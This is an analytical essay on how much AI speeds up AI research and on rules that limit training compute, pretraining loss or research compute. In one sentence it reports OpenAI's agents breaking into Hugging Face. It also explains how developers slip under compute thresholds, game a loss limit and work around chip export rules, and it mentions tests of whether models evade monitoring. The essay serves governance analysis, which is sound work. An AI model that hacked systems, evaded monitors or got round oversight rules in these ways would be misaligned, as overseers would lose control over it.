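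Expert opinion moved a long way in 2026. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt considered it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its employees work four times as fast. Mowshowitz recalls that Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast that year.

In the reply, Tadepalli accepts the acceleration but attributes part of it to the extra compute that faster researchers need. Dividing METR's 80% in the proportions of Tadepalli's formula still leaves AI labour with the largest share, at 44%, followed by research compute at 36% and other causes at 20%.

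Anthropic's accounts fit this explanation. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. METR's confidence about training compute doesn't rule this explanation out, because compute for experiments could have grown faster while training compute stayed on its previous trend. However, Tadepalli assumes that Anthropic could get the extra chips without paying much more for each. If it couldn't, it would have bought fewer, and AI labour would deserve more of the credit.

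How much of the acceleration to credit to AI rather than to extra compute is partly a matter of definition. Anthropic may have needed the extra experiments only because AI had produced the extra ideas, in which case AI set off the whole acceleration. But for a forecast it matters whether the extra compute was necessary. By Tadepalli's formula, doubling the pace of software progress with no extra research compute would take 3.5 times as much labour.

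### What forecasters make of it

Cotra calculates that naively extrapolating METR's finding leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario from April 2025, had already given roughly the same date. In it, AI automates AI research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic's doubling arrived several months ahead of that schedule.

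Six weeks before METR's assessment, Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, but no sudden jump to superintelligence soon. METR's findings seem to weaken his argument that there was no sign of runaway acceleration, while Anthropic's filing seems to strengthen his argument that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources.

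A doubling of speed is compatible with either view, because AI that takes over half of a company's research will speed it up once whether r is 0.7 or 1.9. Distinguishing the views requires seeing whether the pace keeps rising after AI has taken over nearly all the work and the company has stopped adding chips at a growing rate. Neither condition holds at Anthropic yet, so an extrapolation from one year of acceleration assumes a value of r that has not been established.

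### What the earlier breakdowns add

Forecasting models usually give r a single value or let it change smoothly, but progress in the historical cases was much less even. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly moved for nearly three years, then fell quickly. Go programs stayed below professional strength for about nine years between the arrival of Monte Carlo search and AlphaGo. Machine translation had no methods that learned from text until some twenty years after the ALPAC report. The average of r over several decades can be above 1 even if almost nothing worked for long stretches of that time.

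A burst of progress is also poor evidence that the underlying rate has risen, because a company may only be catching up after a stall, as OpenAI may have been in 2026. METR lists an unusually slow earlier period among the reasons its estimate for Anthropic could be too high. A forecaster who starts the baseline in a slow period and extrapolates from the fast period that follows will predict takeoff too early.

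New methods restored returns in different ways, and AI systems doing research could speed up some more than others. Systems that read code constantly should be good at finding faults such as the bugs in OpenAI's pretraining or the numerical error that held back some reinforcement learning experiments. But statistical translation needed large collections of translated text in electronic form, and AlphaGo Zero needed millions of practice games on fast chips, so more researchers in 1970 could not have made up for the lack of either.

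Suppose a three-year stall consists of four consecutive three-month training runs and 24 months of people working out what went wrong. If AI makes the people ten times as fast, their work takes about ten weeks, but the runs still take a year. The stall then lasts a little over 14 months, so it is shortened only by a factor of 2.5. Faster researchers might also need fewer failed runs, which would shorten the stall further. But a takeoff could still contain stalls that last about as long as a few large training runs.

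These cases don't give a reliable probability that returns will recover, because the rate depends on whether a forecaster counts goals or methods. Five of the breakdowns had already happened and have known outcomes: rule-based translation, Cyc, search in Go, the models trained on too little text, and OpenAI's stall. Machines eventually reached the original goal in all five, including Cyc's, since language models now handle a good deal of common sense. But the same basic method clearly recovered only in the last two. In translation and common sense a different method took over, and in Go developers had to add one to search. The recovery rate is therefore 100% for goals and 40% for methods.

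Even if returns had recovered in five cases out of five, that would be weak evidence of how often they recover. A standard 95% interval for the recovery rate would run from 48% to 100%. That interval assumes a random sample, but these cases are famous, often because the recovery was dramatic. The count omits methods that researchers quietly dropped after they stopped improving, and the many years in which returns held up and nobody wrote about it. The waiting times, from about two years to about twenty, vary too much for an average to be very useful.

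Most of the breakdowns also affected one method while others kept improving, as reinforcement learning did when OpenAI's pretraining stalled. Takeoff forecasts cover the whole field, so these cases are better evidence that individual methods will stall than that overall AI progress will.

### If compute grows more slowly

A general slowdown would most likely come from companies increasing compute less quickly. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. Two more years of fourfold annual growth would bring the company's spending to about $640 billion a year. Training runs may also stop getting longer around 2027, and networks may begin to reduce the return on extra chips around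 2028.

According to the figures Ord cites, compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows twelvefold. If compute only doubled each year and efficiency still grew threefold, effective compute would grow sixfold. But slower growth in compute would also mean fewer experiments. With r = 1.2 and Tadepalli's weight of 0.45 on research compute, the yearly efficiency gain would eventually fall from threefold to about 2.1-fold. Effective compute would then grow about fourfold a year instead of twelvefold, or 43% fewer doublings a year.

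That calculation assumes that research labour grows as before. AI systems that do research run on the same chips, so labour would probably grow more slowly too, and the loss would be larger. Better AI could make up for this by taking over tasks that only people can do now, but a developer counting on that would depend on r for what compute used to provide.

Forecasts of a slowdown have a mixed record. *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, noted that the length of tasks that models could complete was growing about tenfold a year, up from 3.3-fold in METR's older estimate. It expected growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute and could no longer grow faster than the total, but still gave a median of three years to human-level AI. But by autumn 2026 Anthropic's progress had sped up, and OpenAI's index scores were still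 on their earlier trend. The reasoning still applies, because no part of a budget can grow faster than the whole for long, but it left out the possibility that pretraining would recover at the same time.

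## What the breakdowns imply for rules based on compute

Forecasters can revise an estimate when returns to compute change, but lawmakers have written amounts of compute into statutes. Such rules assume that more training compute makes a model more capable, and therefore possibly more dangerous. They also rely on a practical advantage, which is that a developer can work out the compute before the model exists. With 10,000 H100 chips running at 40% utilisation for 90 days, the total is

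10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds = 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

An inspector could check that figure against chip purchases and electricity bills. Nobody can test an untrained model for knowledge of biological weapons.

### The thresholds and their legal status

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of October 2023 | 10^26 (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Revoked in January 2025 |
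| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 |

In the EU, a general-purpose model above the compute threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The provider can argue that its model does not pose such a risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as one that does. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law.

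California uses 10^26 FLOP to define a frontier model, and puts the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, partly because its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. New York amended its frontier AI act in early 2026 to bring it closer to California's. Illinois has since passed one too, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the US think tank AEI.

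A compute threshold only determines who has duties, and those duties can still be too narrow. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, California's SB 53 did not cover the break-in (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, calls that gap a mistake. In August OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Starting by January 2027, the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

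### How breakdowns move models across the line

When returns to compute fall, a compute threshold can cover only the weaker of two models. A legal threshold of 7 × 10^23 FLOP in 2022 would have covered Megatron-Turing NLG and exempted Chinchilla, which was generally better.

A developer can also cross a compute threshold without making a more capable model. It might train a small model on extra text because a small model is cheaper to run, or repeat scarce text many times for little benefit. In these cases the rule burdens the developer needlessly, but it doesn't leave a dangerous model unregulated.

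RL can make a model much more capable without pushing it over a compute threshold. The EU and California both count RL compute towards the total, but the early RL runs that brought large gains used little compute. A developer that used 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining could add RL in the same proportion as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero and finish at 9.9 × 10^25, just under California's threshold of 10^26.

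None of these thresholds counts inference compute. MIRI estimated that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times as much inference compute. If so, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26 for a user willing to pay 25 times as much per answer. A company with millions of customers might not be able to afford that, but someone who needs a single dangerous answer probably could.

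Better methods weaken a fixed threshold every year. If they cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, one that took 10^25 FLOP takes 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP two years later. In the example above, the cluster needed for a 90-day run shrinks from about 3,200 chips to about 360. Even at the 1.9-fold yearly gain from Patel and Han's small experiments, the requirement falls to 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP over the same two years.

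Leading developers keep using more compute, so a fixed threshold also covers more models over time. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. A regulator could therefore be overwhelmed by the number of models above the threshold while equally capable ones appear below it.

### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

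On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that this is far less than outsiders had assumed. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) says the total includes reinforcement learning.

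By that count, most of the year's Claude models are not frontier models under California law. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion, points out that "most" may not include the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, which may have used more compute. If they did, Anthropic still has the company-wide duties of a frontier developer, such as publishing a safety framework. But most of its releases would not need the report that California requires with each new frontier model.

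The disclosure also matters for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large clusters. backslashN worries about a proposal called Plan A, which would make new training methods public on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster big enough to use them. Nesov replies that the risk depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that training Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods found since then have cut the compute needed to a third. On those numbers, repeating it would still take about 10^26 FLOP, or some 32,000 H100s running for 90 days, and a cluster that size is hard to hide. Two more years of threefold annual gains would reduce the requirement to about 3,600 chips and make the cluster much easier to hide.

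### Hooker against Heim and Koessler

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab Cohere For AI, made the best-known case against these rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that policymakers had chosen their thresholds with little justification. Small models increasingly outperform much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters did better than the older Falcon with 180 billion, though by the 6ND rule it took about a fifth as much training compute. Techniques applied after training, such as step-by-step reasoning and the use of tools, add capability that is hardly reflected in a FLOP count. If governments use thresholds anyway, Hooker recommends adjusting the thresholds over time and combining compute with other measures of risk.

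Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept much of this in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They call compute a crude proxy for risk and say it should not by itself determine a developer's duties. They defend it as a first filter for finding models that deserve closer examination. Any further duties would then depend on tests of the finished model. Compute has advantages for this purpose that other measures lack. Regulators can know it before training, outsiders can verify it, and a compute threshold exempts small developers because they can't afford to reach it.

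The two sides disagree less about the facts than about what a threshold is for. Heim and Koessler treat it as a filter, which can select too many models because later tests will clear the harmless ones, but must not miss many dangerous ones because nobody examines those any further. The wasted compute of 2020 to 2022 is therefore no great problem for their position. RL and better methods are a serious problem for it, and Anthropic's disclosure is evidence that California's threshold is already too high to work as they intended.

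No schedule for changing the compute threshold can both keep dangerous models regulated and keep small developers exempt. Lowering the threshold would help for a while, but to keep covering the same capability, a regulator would have to divide it by about three each year, and would soon be asking university groups and small companies to file reports. Raising it in step with the largest models would keep the number of regulated developers small, but would exempt models that were still as dangerous as when the rules covered them.

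Another option is to regulate the company. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), suggesting a trigger such as total spending on AI research. A company that spends billions on research would stay covered whether it put the money into pretraining, RL or better data. But a spending trigger wouldn't cover a small company that copies a leading model cheaply.

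### Bandwidth limits on exported chips

Export controls apply the same reasoning to hardware. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that both scored at least 4,800 for processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. It does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992, and its links carry exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

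The bandwidth condition was meant to target chips for large clusters. Slower links between chips should slow a large training cluster but have little effect on buyers who need only a few chips.

Nvidia responded within weeks with the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but had its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. The later H800 was an H100 with its links cut from 900 gigabytes per second to 400.

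Chinese developers could work around the slower links by dividing the training differently. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 2024, using pipeline and expert parallelism and avoiding tensor parallelism, which depends most on fast links inside a server. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Tests by Fernandez and colleagues at the same scale also suggest that developers can work around slower links. Bandwidth would probably matter more in much larger clusters, but the export rule did not stop DeepSeek from training a very strong model on 2,048 chips.

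In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the bandwidth condition. A processing score of 4,800 was now enough to restrict a chip, which covered the A800 and H800. A chip with a score as low as 1,600 was also restricted if it had at least 5.92 points of performance per square millimetre. Without this density condition, a buyer could have used many small chips to replace a few large ones.

The new test measured calculation, which matters most in training. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores only about 2,400 but has very fast memory and the full 900-gigabyte-per-second links. A model generating text reads its parameters from memory for each new token, so fast memory often matters more than fast arithmetic. The H20 was therefore well suited to long reasoning, which developers were just beginning to rely on. In April 2025 the US government made bandwidth a criterion again, this time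 mainly because of inference. It required licences for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or link bandwidth, though it agreed that summer to grant them.

### A limit on perplexity

Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining losses partly to propose a different kind of limit. Developers would agree on a level of pretraining loss, along with other measurements, and would not go below it until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One example would be a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning. He expects models to become harder to audit as their loss falls into the range where he foresees further transformative capabilities.

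A loss limit avoids two weaknesses of a compute threshold. If extra compute stops helping, the loss stays the same and the developer can keep training. If a new method gets the same loss from a tenth of the compute, the limit still applies. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason. Developers can also use scaling laws to forecast a planned model's loss, which would give them some warning before they reached the limit.

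But pretraining loss leaves out RL, which was the first of three objections Kaplan raised in his reply for Anthropic. Faisal reports that Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

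A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on a model's capability but no upper bound.

His second objection is that a developer could make a model's loss look worse with almost no reduction in its capability. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never writes the letter Z gives zero probability to every token containing it, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. A subtler version would be enough to get around a limit. If one token in a thousand is of a type the model has learned to avoid, and each gets a probability of e^−50, these tokens add 50/1,000 = 0.05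 to the average loss. That would raise a model's loss from 0.69 to 0.74 and hide about four months of progress at OpenAI's 2026 rate.

Auditors who read the training code would notice a missing letter, and a little extra training could reveal abilities that a developer had hidden. Changes with a legitimate purpose, such as a new tokenizer or training the model to predict several tokens at once, are harder cases. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token and would make its models look closer to a common limit. OpenAI employees answered that the numbers were easy to adjust. They are probably right in this case, since measuring loss per character on a shared test would correct for the difference.

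Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more RL, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) that Anthropic has thousands of RL training environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov's comparison of models with downloadable weights suggests that, if leading companies are similar, a loss limit could at most cut the pace of progress to about half (95% interval: 35% to 75%). Progress could be faster than this if companies moved their researchers and chips into RL. It could also be slower, because Shen and colleagues found that RL brings smaller gains when the pretrained model is weaker. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may be good enough for RL alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

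Larsen and colleagues also worry that researchers would go on finding better methods under a loss limit, and that a company could apply them all at once when the limit ended. Someone who stole the methods could apply them sooner. If gw is right about OpenAI's stall, the steep fall in loss in 2026 shows what can happen when accumulated methods are applied together, since the company had two years of improvements waiting for a training run that worked. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because it would buy time and others could correct its flaws later. They would like it much more if it also limited research into better pretraining methods.

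### A limit on research compute

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) of the AI Futures Project propose limiting that research directly. Each company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would verify. Their example company uses 64% of its compute for research that makes AI more capable, 19% to serve customers and 4% for other research such as safety. A cap on capabilities research would force it to move compute to the other uses. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

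Under Tadepalli's formula, cutting research compute from 64% to 15%, which leaves 23% of it, would roughly halve the speed of software progress (0.23^0.45 = 0.52) if research labour stayed the same. But AIs that do research run on the capped chips too. If all the labour came from AI and shrank in proportion to compute, progress would fall to 23% of its original speed. Tadepalli sees the importance of research compute in Anthropic's acceleration as a reason to favour rules that restrict it.

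A percentage cap becomes less restrictive as companies buy more chips. If a company's total compute grows fourfold a year, 15% of it will equal 64% of the original total after about a year. Larsen and Dean recognise that this delay would probably not be enough, and want governments to use it to prepare a more durable policy.

The cap also depends on distinguishing capabilities research from other work. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, and acknowledge many edge cases. The fuller version that Dean and Larsen (2026) published under the same title suggests that each report describe about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capabilities research, so that readers can judge whether they were classified correctly. Companies could at first include the reports in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires. With stronger auditing, Dean and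 Larsen think the error could stay around 6% even if companies tried to cheat. A company could still mislabel its research or run it on another company's chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already proposes compute allocation as one of three public measures of progress.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has instead proposed that companies wait a set number of days after training a frontier model before using it for AI research. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate compute caps as equal to this delay or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, since a cap slows research immediately and a delay has more lasting benefits.

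Kaplan would replace the single loss limit with a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up research. The table compares how the main proposals would fare under the changes that have disrupted compute thresholds.

| What the rule limits | Extra pretraining compute stops helping | Pretraining methods improve | Developers turn to RL | Users pay for longer reasoning |
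|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Covers models that are no more capable | Lets more capable models through | Counts RL, but small runs barely register | Leaves it out |
| Pretraining loss | Still works | Still works | Leaves it out | Leaves it out |
| Capability score | Still works | Still works | Still works | Works if testers spend as much as users would |
| Share of compute for research | Still slows other research | Slows the search, but the permitted share achieves more | Covers RL | Leaves customers' use unlimited |

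A capability score holds up best against changes in method, but it has the same problems as benchmarks and the indexes that combine them. Kaplan's measure of how much AI speeds up research is no more precise so far. METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, so whether a company had broken a limit of "twice as fast" would depend on the auditor's choice of method. A company can also only measure a finished model's capability after training it, by which time someone could steal the model or use it to develop the next one.
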